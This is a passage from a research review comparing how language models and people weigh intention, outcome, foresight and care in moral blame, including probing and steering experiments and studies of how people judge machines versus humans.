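Two studies from 2026 suggest that newer models' judgments still depend on more than the outcome. *CORDA* (2026) used four dilemmas that each sacrifice one person to save five but differ in how directly the agent causes the death. The models' choices depended on this directness as well as on the number of deaths. *CORDA* warns against treating this as strong evidence of moral principle, because safety training teaches models to avoid anything that looks like harm, and a direct killing looks more like harm than an indirect one.

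The other, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), compared five models with people on stories in which someone either discloses something or keeps quiet. Most of the models agreed with people that disclosure reflects better on a person's character. But on a six-point scale, the models rated the discloser's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and competitive motives 1.07 points lower. A model can therefore reach the same verdict as people while attributing different motives, so matching verdicts are weak evidence that the model gives intention the same weight as people do.

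### Knowing the risk and being able to know it

Judgments of accidents depend on what the agent knew. The best recent evidence on this comes from medicine. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the main stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked, used drugs or ate badly. The human answers come from an earlier study that used the same questions.

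People and models gave almost the same average rating for Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). Models that reasoned first also stayed close to people when rating his responsibility for the disease and for missing out on the transplant, but models that answered straight away held him less responsible. Switching reasoning on raised responsibility ratings in five of the seven models that offer both modes, by more than 0.7 points on average for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash. Ratings for Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite barely changed or dropped slightly.

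Models with and without reasoning were, however, much less willing than people to say that it was the patient's own fault that he didn't get the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that models assign the causal part of blame but are reluctant to condemn. That may be right, but the fault question appeared in a separate set of stories, used a seven-point scale, and followed a question about who should get the kidney. Models overwhelmingly chose to decide this at random. Reasoning models chose Patient A 9.4% of the time and non-reasoning models 24.7%, compared with 67.6% for people. These choices could explain the fault answers, since anyone who thinks a lottery is fair has good reason to deny that losing out is anyone's fault, whatever they think of the drinking.

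The second set of stories also varied what Patient B knew about the danger to his kidneys:

- He knew about it.
- He didn't know, but could easily have found out, and most people around him knew.
- He didn't know and couldn't easily have found out, and most people around him didn't know either.

Models drew little distinction between a patient who foresaw the harm and one who didn't but should have. They assigned far less responsibility and fault to a patient who had no real way of foreseeing it. In three further versions, somebody gave the patient false reassurance, and the models excused him about as much as if he had never had access to the facts. It made no difference whether the reassurance came from a person or an AI.

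Malle and colleagues' path model predicts roughly this pattern for unintentional harm, where blame depends on whether the agent had the capacity to prevent it. Surprisingly, the human responses hardly changed across the three levels of knowledge. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models apply a textbook principle of informed choice while people rely on intuition, and they cite Cushman in support. But Cushman's results count against this explanation, because the agent's beliefs were the strongest influence on his participants' judgments of wrongness and blame.

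Another possibility is that people didn't believe the story. Most readers know that heavy drinking is bad for you, and may have doubted that Patient B had no way to find out. A model may be more inclined to accept what the vignette says. If so, part of the difference between people and models comes from how literally they read the story, not how much weight they give to foresight. A vignette about an obscure industrial chemical would help separate these explanations.

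The patient always falls ill, so the experiment can't measure how much weight the models give to outcomes. He also harms himself, which may invite more sympathy than harming a friend would.

### Which precautions count

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated an experiment by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger on how ordinary people decide whether someone who caused an accident was negligent. In every version, the person skipped a precaution. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution and whether it was cheap or expensive. Participants said whether the person was negligent and how confident they were, and Jaeger combined the two answers into a 21-point score.

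Legal textbooks give the cost of a precaution more weight than what other people do. On the standard economic test, someone is negligent for skipping a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. What other people do is only evidence of what is reasonable. Jaeger's participants and the models both gave more weight to what other people do than to the cost. The table shows how many points each change added to the negligence score.

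| Judge | Precaution is common, not rare | Precaution is cheap, not expensive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 (not significant) |
| Models playing invented people | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models answering as themselves | 8.50 | 6.75 |
| Mistral Medium playing invented people | 7.42 | 1.69 |

The number of trials suggests that the model averages cover seven models, although the article lists eight, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Every model judged the agent more negligent when the precaution was common. When role-playing invented people, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to common practice than to cost.

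This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that models exaggerate human effects, because it uses points on the rating scale rather than Cohen's d. Common practice moved the models' scores about twice as far as people's. Cost moved them about four times as far, but the human figure for cost is imprecise, so the second ratio is very uncertain. The scoring method may account for part of the gap. A judge who is always confident scores near one end of the 21-point scale, so a confident model would show larger differences than a hesitant person even if both changed their verdict equally often. The yes-or-no verdicts, reported separately, would show whether that happened.

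Arbel offers two explanations for the effect of cost. Models may have learned the economic test from legal writing, or people may also care about cost and Jaeger's 99 participants were too few to show it. Telling a model to answer as an invented person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education, cut the effect of cost from 6.75 to 4.41 points. This gives the first explanation some support, since the effect should shrink if the economic test is part of how the model answers by default. But role-play also moved the effect of common practice further from the human figure, so it doesn't bring models closer to people in every respect. Arbel proposes repeating the human experiment with a larger sample.

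This identifies two weights on care, one for each reason to expect a precaution. An accident happens in every case, so the results can't show whether a model condemns carelessness itself or only carelessness that hurts somebody. Distinguishing the two would require cases in which the agent is careless but no accident follows.

### Simulated jurors

Criminal law sorts harmful acts much as the four-cell design does. Murder is intentional harm, attempted murder is a failed attempt to harm, and negligent killing is an accident for which the law still holds someone responsible. Asking a model to pick the charge would therefore be a natural test of how it weighs intention and outcome.

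*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) provides most of what such a test needs. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 contested criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. The cases cover around 400 possible charges, which include attempts and distinguish intentional, reckless and negligent conduct. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and chose either "not guilty" or the most serious charge they thought the evidence supported. In one case, a woman killed her partner by stabbing him once during a fight, after he had threatened her for weeks. One simulated juror chose manslaughter, describing the killing as reckless but not intentional.

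Wu tested whether a statement from the defendant changes the verdict. An expert rated the severity of each charge from 0 to 15, and Wu compared the average severity with and without the statement. Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. In 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts slightly harsher on average, partly because some jurors read remorse as an admission of guilt.

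The severity score combines several factors, so a drop of three points could mean that the juror stopped believing the defendant meant to kill, or that the juror accepted a plea of self-defence. Wu doesn't break the verdicts down by mental state, so the study doesn't show how much each factor affects the score. The decisions are public, and someone could count how often each model infers intention, recklessness or negligence from the same evidence. Measuring the effect of the outcome would require new cases in which the victim survives the same stabbing.

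Even then, a model that matches people on blame might still differ from them on punishment. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, models agreed with people about who was responsible but did not use that judgment to choose who got the kidney.

### What researchers have measured

| Quantity | Evidence from language models | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intention weight: harmful or innocent intention, same outcome | Indirect. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 found harm less permissible as a means than as a side effect (Fränken and colleagues) | A version in which the agent means harm and one in which he doesn't |
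| Outcome weight for an agent who means no harm | Larger than in people by Cohen's d for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 (Almeida and colleagues) | Current models, models that reason first, differences in rating points |
| Outcome effect for an agent who means harm | None found | A failed attempt next to a successful one |
| Accident compared with failed attempt | None found | Both cells in one study, with people rating the same stories |
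| Foresight weight | Little difference between knowing a risk and easily being able to learn of it, and much less blame when the agent couldn't have known (Hosseini and colleagues). Agent awareness studied only for causation (Nie and colleagues) | Harm to another person, risks that readers don't already know about |
| Care weight | Common practice counted about twice as much as for people, and cost also counted for more (Arbel) | Carelessness that harms nobody |
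| Choice between intentional, reckless and negligent charges | Twenty models made the choice, but only overall severity is reported (Wu) | Verdicts by mental state, matched cases with and without harm |

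## How models infer intention, and what happens inside them

A judge can weigh intention against outcome, but can also use the outcome to decide what the agent intended. The best-known evidence is the side-effect effect, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated in 2003 by giving the chairman story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Liu and colleagues recount that Knobe also gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers. In that story, 77% called the harmful side effect intentional and 30% called the helpful one intentional, a split similar to the one for the chairman.

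### Two routes from outcome to judgment

According to the theory of dyadic morality, people who see suffering infer that somebody meant it. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) expresses this as a function in which the inferred intention depends on the actual intention and on whether the result was good or bad, and cites the side-effect effect as evidence. A simple version fits the four-cell formula. Let I and O be 1 or 0 as before, and suppose that a harmful outcome makes the agent's intention seem worse by an amount c:

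perceived intention = I + c·O

If the judge gives perceived intention a weight wI and the outcome itself a weight wO, the rating becomes

J = b0 + wI·(I + c·O) + wO·O = b0 + wI·I + (wO + c·wI)·O

The measured outcome weight, bO, is therefore wO + c·wI. In the invented wrongness ratings for Grace's story, bI was 4 and bO was 1. A judge who reads her intention correctly (c = 0) and gives a little weight to the death itself (wO = 1) would produce those ratings. So would a judge who gives weight only to intention (wO = 0) but infers more of it when somebody dies (c = 0.25). To tell these judges apart, a researcher has to ask them what Grace intended as well as how wrong she was.

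The chairman case doesn't isolate the effect of outcome on judgments of intention, because he expects the side effect in both versions. The stories therefore differ in what he knowingly does as well as in what happens, and someone who calls the harm intentional may be reacting to his decision to go ahead despite expecting it. Grace expects nothing bad when she picks up what she thinks is sugar, so a judge who sees ill will in her accident has probably inferred it from the death. Knobe found that people judge intention differently when a foreseen result is bad, but his finding doesn't show whether an unforeseen result has the same influence.

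### The side-effect effect before and after fine-tuning

Almeida and colleagues found the chairman asymmetry in chatbots. To find its source, *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares chatbots with their pretrained versions, which have only learned to predict text. The study used open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

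Each model rated every scenario 283 times, at temperatures drawn at random between 0.85 and 1.15. The gap is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones. The human figures come from an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios.

| Judge | Gap before fine-tuning | Harmful, after | Helpful, after | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
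| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

All six models showed little asymmetry before fine-tuning and a clear asymmetry afterward. Raimondi and colleagues argue that models pick up the asymmetry from human text during pretraining, which doesn't enforce it, and that fine-tuning then rewards the kind of consistent evaluations people prefer. They can't tell which part of fine-tuning is responsible.

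They also suggest that models amplify the human bias, but only the two larger Gemma models do. The gap in the Llama and Mistral models is about half the human one. The larger Llama and Mistral rate harmful side effects a little higher than people do, but they rate helpful ones about two points higher, which narrows the gap. The gap grows with model size only in the Gemma family.

A small gap before fine-tuning could mean that the pretrained model judges both kinds of side effect alike, or that it can't do the task. A pretrained model may continue the prompt with any plausible number, and random numbers between 0 and 10 would also produce a gap near zero. The average ratings of the six pretrained models, all between 3.5 and 5.6, don't rule this out. Researchers could check by asking the same models about someone who plainly wants to kill and someone who slips. If the pretrained versions can't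 tell those two cases apart, their small gap is weak evidence about the side-effect effect.

Newer chatbots reliably reproduce Knobe's finding. Liu and colleagues scored four models on the probability that their answers supported the same conclusion as the human answers. The average was 0.968 with the original stories, 0.924 with paraphrased ones and 0.916 with the names of people and places removed. DeepSeek V3.2 named the source of the story in every run and GPT-OSS-120b in only 5% of runs, yet both scored above 0.99. A model therefore doesn't need to recognise the study to reproduce its result, although it may have learned the pattern from text it can't identify. The score measures only whether the effect exists and its direction, so a model could score well while greatly exaggerating the effect.

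### Looking for the effect in particular layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. By the last layer, the hidden state at the final token determines the model's next word. Raimondi and colleagues used these states to look for the side-effect effect in three steps:

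1. They ran each scenario through the fine-tuned model and recorded the hidden state at the final token after every layer.
2. They averaged the states over the 40 harmful scenarios and over the 40 helpful ones, and took the difference at each layer.
3. They repeated this with the pretrained model and compared the two sets of differences.

The harmful and helpful averages were close together at every layer of the pretrained models, but moved apart in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models. This difference could simply mean that the model represents harm as bad, so Raimondi and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They ran a scenario through the pretrained model up to a given layer, then passed the resulting hidden state to the fine-tuned model, whose remaining layers produced the rating. They repeated this for every layer. At the most effective layer, the gap fell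 from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B.

The hidden state after layer 11 contains everything that layers 1 to 11 have added, so patching it replaces what all eleven layers have added. The result is a hybrid with pretrained lower layers and fine-tuned upper layers. Raimondi and colleagues describe this as patching a single layer and conclude that the bias sits in a small set of middle and later layers, which is a stronger claim than their algorithm supports.

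In Llama, patching at layer 11, only about a third of the way up, still left a small gap, even though the fine-tuned middle and later layers were all still running. If those layers produced the asymmetry unaided, it should have survived, so they seem to depend on something that fine-tuning changed lower down. It's also possible that the patched model no longer distinguishes the scenarios and gives them all similar numbers. Raimondi and colleagues report the gap after patching but not the two averages behind it, which would help settle this.

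The patch also appears to undo much of what fine-tuning did, not just the side-effect effect. Average accuracy on four standard tests fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, dropped from 55.9% to 46.1%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three patched models scored within one point of their pretrained versions.

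The study is good evidence that fine-tuning matters, but weaker evidence about where the change happens. Two experiments would narrow down the location. One would replace only what a single layer adds to the hidden state. The other would reverse the patch, putting hidden states from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one to see whether they create the asymmetry.

### A benchmark for responsibility and blame

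The chairman stories test one pattern in judgments of intention. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, cover more of what goes into blame. Drawing partly on Malle and colleagues' path model, they chose five properties of an agent that should affect how much responsibility or blame people assign:

- **Intention**: the agent performed the act deliberately.
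- **Voluntariness**: the agent acted freely, without coercion, orders or strong pressure.
- **Foreknowledge**: the agent knew the outcome could follow, or should have foreseen it.
- **Controllability**: the agent had the practical means to prevent the outcome.
- **Obligation**: the agent had a duty to prevent it.

About five eighths of the questions use vignettes built from 11 templates, which cover events such as a traffic accident, an allergic reaction and a drowning. The rest use short third-person stories that a language model adapted from quarrels on the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also drew on. All the questions appear in English and Chinese. In one vignette, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between buildings A and B. The general doesn't know that there are workers inside building A. The platoon leader does, and picks A. A soldier who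 also knows takes part in the strike, and the workers are injured. For each of the three, the model rates responsibility as high, medium, low or none, and answers a separate question about blame.

Two social psychologists independently answered the 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues kept the 7,639 (86.8%) on which the two agreed, then tested 32 models with four kinds of prompt. One score is how often a model's answer exactly matches the experts' answer. The other, calculated on the vignettes, is a rank correlation between the model's ordering of the people in a story and the experts' ordering. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

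Grok-4.3 did best on both, with 58.00% exact agreement and a rank correlation of 0.627. Across all 32 models, average agreement was 43.10% for responsibility and 39.82% for blame. The experts chose "high" for about 43% of the responsibility labels and 32% of the blame labels, so on responsibility the average model did no better than one that always answered "high". But many of the 32 models are very small. The nine that Yu and colleagues reached through online services averaged 54.50% for responsibility and 52.59% for blame. Stronger models may well do better, since those nine include smaller, cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini.

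Models were better at ranking people by blame than at judging how much blame each deserved. Grok's rank correlation for blame was 0.702, but it matched the exact label only 60.03% of the time. Its rank correlation for responsibility fell from 0.665 when the people had no relevant ties to 0.320 in chains of command and 0.231 when one person supervised the other. The supervision stories have only two people each, so their correlations are coarse, but the other leading models show the same drop.

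Asking models to reason step by step raised average agreement from 40.45% to 43.13%. Telling them to go through the five properties before answering raised it less, to 41.93%. The models may already consider the right properties but combine them differently from the experts, or they may misjudge the properties. The answers alone can't show which, so Yu and colleagues looked at the models' hidden states.

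### Reading hidden states with a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read one fact from a model's hidden state. If z is the hidden state, the probe calculates

p = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here p is the estimated probability that, say, the agent acted deliberately. The weights w, one for each number in z, and the constant b are learned from stories with known answers, while the language model stays unchanged. Researchers prefer such a simple classifier because a more complicated one could compute the answer itself, so its success would show little about what the model had already represented (*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, 2026).

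Yu and colleagues scored their probes by balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on cases where the property is present and its accuracy on cases where it is absent. Agents act deliberately in 70.8% of the questions, so a probe that always output "deliberate" would have an ordinary accuracy of 70.8% but a balanced accuracy of 50% (the average of 100% and 0%), the same as guessing. For the vignettes, Yu and colleagues trained each probe on seven types of event and tested it on the eighth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing what happens in a particular kind of story.

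Researchers probed five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, just before each model wrote its verdict. Intention and obligation were the easiest properties to detect, with balanced accuracy approaching 90% in the three larger models. Foreknowledge was harder to detect, especially in the two smallest models, and results for voluntariness and controllability varied by model.

Three checks tested whether the probes' success was misleading. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored near 50%, so the procedure doesn't find patterns in noise. Probes limited to 64 random combinations of the hidden state generally did worse than full ones. The most demanding check replaced the hidden state with counts of short letter sequences in the story. Probes using the hidden state did better than those using the counts in most layers of the three larger models, but less consistently in the two smallest,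 where wording alone may explain much of the result.

Another concern is that the probe was applied after the model had written out its reasoning, so it may have been picking up a statement there that the general acted deliberately. Yu and colleagues therefore trained new probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Averaged over models, properties and layers, balanced accuracy was 73.8% at the end of the prompt and 71.1% between the reasoning and the verdict, so the information was available as soon as the model had read the story.

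### Steering the judgment

A probe can read information that the model never uses. A hidden state might reveal the platoon leader's name, for example, without the name having any effect on blame. To test whether a property affects the verdict, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the verdict moves. This is called steering:

h′ = h + η·α·v

The original hidden state is h, and v is a direction in which the probe's estimate for the property rises. Yu and colleagues built v from the probe's weights, removed the parts it shared with the probes for the other properties, and scaled it to length 1. The size of the push is α, which they set to 8 for the main test. The sign η is +1 to strengthen the property and −1 to weaken it.

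Suppose the model assigns medium blame to the general. Pushing towards intention should raise the answer to high, and pushing away should lower it to low or none. The question counts as a success only if both pushes work, though only one push is possible when the original answer is already at one end of the scale. Almost any large push might change an answer, so Yu and colleagues compared each result with the model's normal answer, its answer after an equally large push in a random direction, and its answer after a push based on a probe with shuffled labels. A property passed at a given layer if it succeeded on significantly more than half of the questions in all three comparisons.

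| Property | How well probes read it | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Approaching 90% in the three larger models | Passed in all five models, for responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers |
| Obligation | Approaching 90% in the three larger models | Same as intention |
| Foreknowledge | Weaker, especially in the two smallest models | Passed for both questions in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models |
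| Voluntariness | Varied by model | Passed in all five models, but only at some layers |
| Controllability | Varied by model | Passed least often, at isolated layers |

The model may still use a property that fails this test, because a property that decides 40% of the cases would fall short of the required majority. The passes are stronger evidence, but they have another possible explanation. Just before a verdict, the hidden state also contains the verdict that is forming. Deliberate acts usually attract more blame, so a probe for intention may partly learn to detect a coming verdict of high blame. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction would then raise the blame directly, without changing how the model represents the agent's intention. Neither the random direction nor the shuffled labels would reveal this, and Yu and colleagues removed the overlap with the other four properties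 but not with the verdict.

The depth at which steering works fits this explanation. Of the 50 combinations of model, question and property, 33 passed when steered 60% of the way through the layers, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a hidden state holding moral information and that information reaching the judgment. In its Llama and Qwen models, a good-or-bad judgment reached half its final strength between 60% and 90% of the way through the layers. Steering may work best at these depths because the judgment is forming there.

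Yu and colleagues' strongest reply is a version of the experiment in which they steered the model at the end of the prompt and let it write its reasoning and verdict as usual. Some effects remained, mostly in the Llama models, but they were uneven across properties and layers. A direct test would be to train a sixth probe on the verdict and remove that probe's direction as well.

The size of the push is also hard to interpret. A push of 8 may be small for one model and large for another, and may produce hidden states that no real story would. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) avoids this in an experiment where Gemma 4 12B rated how competitive or kind a person's motives were. A push of 1 equals the difference between the average hidden states for competitive and for kind motives, and the experiment used this difference for steering. The probe's own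 direction "proved unusable as an intervention", so a direction that is good for reading a property can still be useless for changing it.

### What "intention" means in these results

Yu and colleagues define intention as performing the act deliberately, so that they can vary it separately from foreknowledge. This makes the finding that models represent and use intention easy to overinterpret. Grace deliberately stirs the powder into the coffee in all four versions of her story, so by this definition her intention never changes. The accidental poisoning and the murder differ in foreknowledge, which probes detect less well and which changed blame in only some of the models. Yu and colleagues also count foreknowledge as present when someone should have foreseen the harm but didn't, so it doesn't distinguish a poisoner from a negligent colleague.

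Obligation has a similar problem, because in the vignettes it depends entirely on a person's role. A probe for obligation may be detecting who is in charge rather than who has a duty to prevent harm, since the two usually go together.

Every story in the benchmark ends in harm, so O is always 1 in the four-cell formula. Even with a label for harmful intention, the data could therefore show only bI + bIO, the effect of intention when harm occurs. They can't show how much weight the outcome carries, and they include no failed attempts.

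The human labels also come from a narrow source: two specialists who were told to consider whether the agent acted intentionally, knowingly, voluntarily or against an obligation. Their answers are bound to follow the theory more closely than laypeople's would. Keeping only the questions they agreed on removed 17% of the Reddit questions and 11% of the vignette questions, and these were probably the harder cases. These problems limit what can be concluded from the 58% agreement, but they don't affect the steering results, which don't use the experts' verdicts.

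The same tools could test whether a model infers intention from an outcome. Researchers would train a probe to detect whether Grace means to kill her friend, using only stories in which nobody gets hurt so that the outcome gives no clue, and then apply it to her accident. If the probe detected more intent to kill when the friend dies than when she is fine, with Grace's belief unchanged, the difference would be an estimate of c inside the model. The probe might react to any mention of death, so the experiment would also need a version in which the powder is harmless and the friend dies of something unrelated.

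## Evidence that people judge machines by harm and humans by intention

A second body of experiments asks people to judge the actions of machines, rather than asking language models to judge. Its best-known claim, from *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021), is that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes".

The book reports more than 80 randomized experiments with 5,904 people in the United States, who took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that the actor was a person in one and a machine in the other. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version, and nobody judged both versions of a scenario.

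Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was. The book converts these ratings to scales from 0 to 1. For harm and intention, 0 means "not at all" and 1 means "extremely". For wrongness, 0 means extremely right, 0.5 means neutral and 1 means extremely wrong, so the scale also covers good deeds.

### An accident, a gamble and a flag

In one scenario, a supermarket's human driver or its driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian. People rated the accident as more harmful when the car drove itself, although the injury was the same. They also judged the human driver's action more favorably and were more likely to say they would have done the same. Across a group of scenarios that includes this one, the average rating was on the "right" side of neutral for the human and on the "wrong" side for the machine.

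In another scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or gamble on saving everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed and many people died, participants thought much better of the politician than of the algorithm. They judged the two about equally when the decision-maker chose the safe option.

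People sometimes judge humans more harshly than machines. In a third scenario, a cleaner or a robot wipes a bathroom floor with an old national flag and throws it away. People judged this as more wrong and more intentional when a human did it. They were also harsher on humans than on machines for discriminating in hiring and admissions, but gave humans more credit for correcting such discrimination.

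### The equations for humans and machines

To summarise the scenarios, Hidalgo and colleagues used more than 27,000 individual responses to predict wrongness (W) from perceived harm (H) and perceived intention (I):

W = B1·H + B2·I + B3·H·I + η + ε

Here η is how severely a participant rates things in general, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. As in Li and colleagues' study of praise and blame, H and I are the participants' own ratings. The book estimates each coefficient with and without η and gets similar results. These are the first estimates it lists:

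| Actor | Harm (B1) | Intention (B2) | Harm × intention (B3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |

Suppose someone rates the falling-tree accident 0.8 for harm and 0.1 for intention. To see what the injury contributes, compare it with an equally unintentional swerve that hurts nobody (H = 0). The terms without harm cancel, which leaves 0.8 × (B1 + 0.1 × B3):

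- **Human driver:** 0.8 × (0.182 + 0.051) = 0.19
- **Driverless car:** 0.8 × (0.345 + 0.030) = 0.30

The injury adds about 1.6 times as much wrongness when the driver is a machine. If the same person thought the act was deliberate and rated intention 0.9, the harm would add about the same amount for both, 0.51 for the human and 0.49 for the machine. In these equations, harm adds more wrongness for a machine than for a human when perceived intention is below about 0.78.

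This evidence supports a difference in how people judge humans and machines, but the claim that they judge machines by harm and humans by intention overstates it. For both, harm ratings alone explained more than 40% of the variation in judgments of wrongness, while intention ratings alone explained at most 2%, which suggests that people judge both mainly by harm.

This is probably because the scenarios include good deeds. People give more credit for correcting an unfair decision on purpose, and they condemn deliberate discrimination more than an honest mistake, so intention makes them judge actions less wrong in some scenarios and more wrong in others. The question was only whether the action was intentional, not whether the agent meant harm. Yu and colleagues' definition of intention has the same limit.

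More accurately, intention adds more to the perceived wrongness of a harmful act when a human commits it than when a machine does. With harm at 0.8, raising intention from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to the wrongness of a human's act and 0.07 to a machine's. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo calls intent irrelevant to how people judge machines. The book describes the slogan as a simplification, since the product of harm and intention also affects how people judge machines.

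### Some intention even in accidents

People also rated intention itself differently for humans and machines. Their ratings for humans formed two clusters, one high and one low, while their ratings for machines formed a single cluster in between. In most scenarios, people saw the human's action as more intentional. The exceptions, where the machine's action seemed more intentional, were accidents. The book counts six of these but lists seven: an excavator digging through an unmarked grave, four car accidents, a wrongly played national anthem and a flag destroyed during a demolition.

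Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see an accident as bad luck when a human causes it and as an error when a machine does. People can then excuse the human completely but still feel that the machine did something it shouldn't have.

Participants' explanations in another study fit this pattern for humans. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) found that people described human wrongdoers either as fully responsible or as having made a mistake. They tended to describe AI systems as programmed, and so as having no intention. These descriptions of AI don't obviously fit with ratings in the middle of the scale.

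The question may be ambiguous when asked about a machine. One person might rate the driverless car at 0 because cars don't have intentions, and another might rate it much higher because the car swerved exactly as it was programmed to. The book's plots show the average for each scenario, and a middling average could come from this kind of disagreement. Ratings of machine intention also varied with who was judging. By the book's estimates, a religious Hispanic man would on average rate a machine's intention 0.16 higher than a non-religious white woman would.

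If people interpret the question about a machine's intention in different ways, their ratings will be noisy, and a regression underestimates the effect of a noisy measure. Intention could therefore look less important for machines just because people were less sure what they were rating.

### What the ratings can't separate

The experimenters assigned whether the actor was a human or a machine, but they did not assign the actor's intention. Participants rated intention after reading the whole story, including its ending, so the harm and their own disapproval may both have influenced the rating. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling it a "heroic assumption" to put harm, intention and wrongness in one equation when all three depend on whether the actor is a human or a machine.

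Kupfer and colleagues call reasoning from an outcome to a state of mind "backwards inference". The c·O term represents this inference in the earlier formula for perceived intention, I + c·O. In the book's regression, the effect of c·O on wrongness would be counted as an effect of intention.

This would create a difference between humans and machines if c were larger for humans, and one set of experiments suggests that it can be. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven vignette experiments that varied whether an action had good or bad consequences. When the vignettes included language about the actor's state of mind, people rated a human's action as more intentional if the consequences were bad, but the consequences did not affect intention ratings for a robot. Under those conditions, a regression like the book's would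 understate how much outcomes affect judgments of humans.

However, the result depended on wording. After the researchers removed the mental language and clarified the question about responsibility, people attributed more intention to both robots and humans when the consequences were good.

The tsunami scenario avoids part of the problem, because Hidalgo and colleagues assigned its outcome. In two of the versions, the politician and the algorithm take the same gamble, and whether it succeeds depends only on luck. Participants thought much better of the politician in both endings. If people judged machines mainly by results, they should have approved of the algorithm at least as much as the politician when the gamble succeeded. The outcome could still have changed their view of the algorithm more than their view of the politician, but that would not explain why they preferred the politician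 after a success. Perhaps people admire a human for trying to save everyone and expect a machine to take the safe option.

The slogan has a similar difficulty with trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. In their book, Hidalgo and colleagues say that their principle explains why people prefer machines to make the sacrifice, as an earlier experiment found. But when they repeated that experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight effect in the same direction, which wasn't statistically significant.

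### Giving the machine more agency

In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) then tested why the judgments differ. They recruited 719 people in the United Kingdom and kept 625 after attention checks. Each participant read about an actor called Alice, who was human in one condition and a machine in the other four. The four machine descriptions combined high or low agency (the ability to plan and act) with high or low experience (the ability to feel). Participants then judged nine scenarios, most of them from the book, including the falling tree, the failed tsunami rescue and the flag.

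Zhang and colleagues first combined the four machine conditions and fitted the same kind of equation as before:

- **Human:** W = 0.161 + 0.204·H + 0.372·I + 0.226·H·I
- **Machine:** W = 0.199 + 0.334·H + 0.216·I + 0.158·H·I

The intention coefficients are now positive, probably because none of the nine scenarios ends well. These results fit the claim that people judge machines by harm and humans by intention better. The coefficient for intention is larger than the one for harm when people judge humans and smaller when they judge machines, although both factors matter in both cases.

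The equations also give a prediction for each of the four cells. The table uses 0.8 for a high rating of harm or intention and 0.1 for a low one.

| Actor | No harm | Accidental harm | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Machine | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

For a human, the failed attempt is worse than the accident. For a machine, the order reverses, which makes bI − bO negative.

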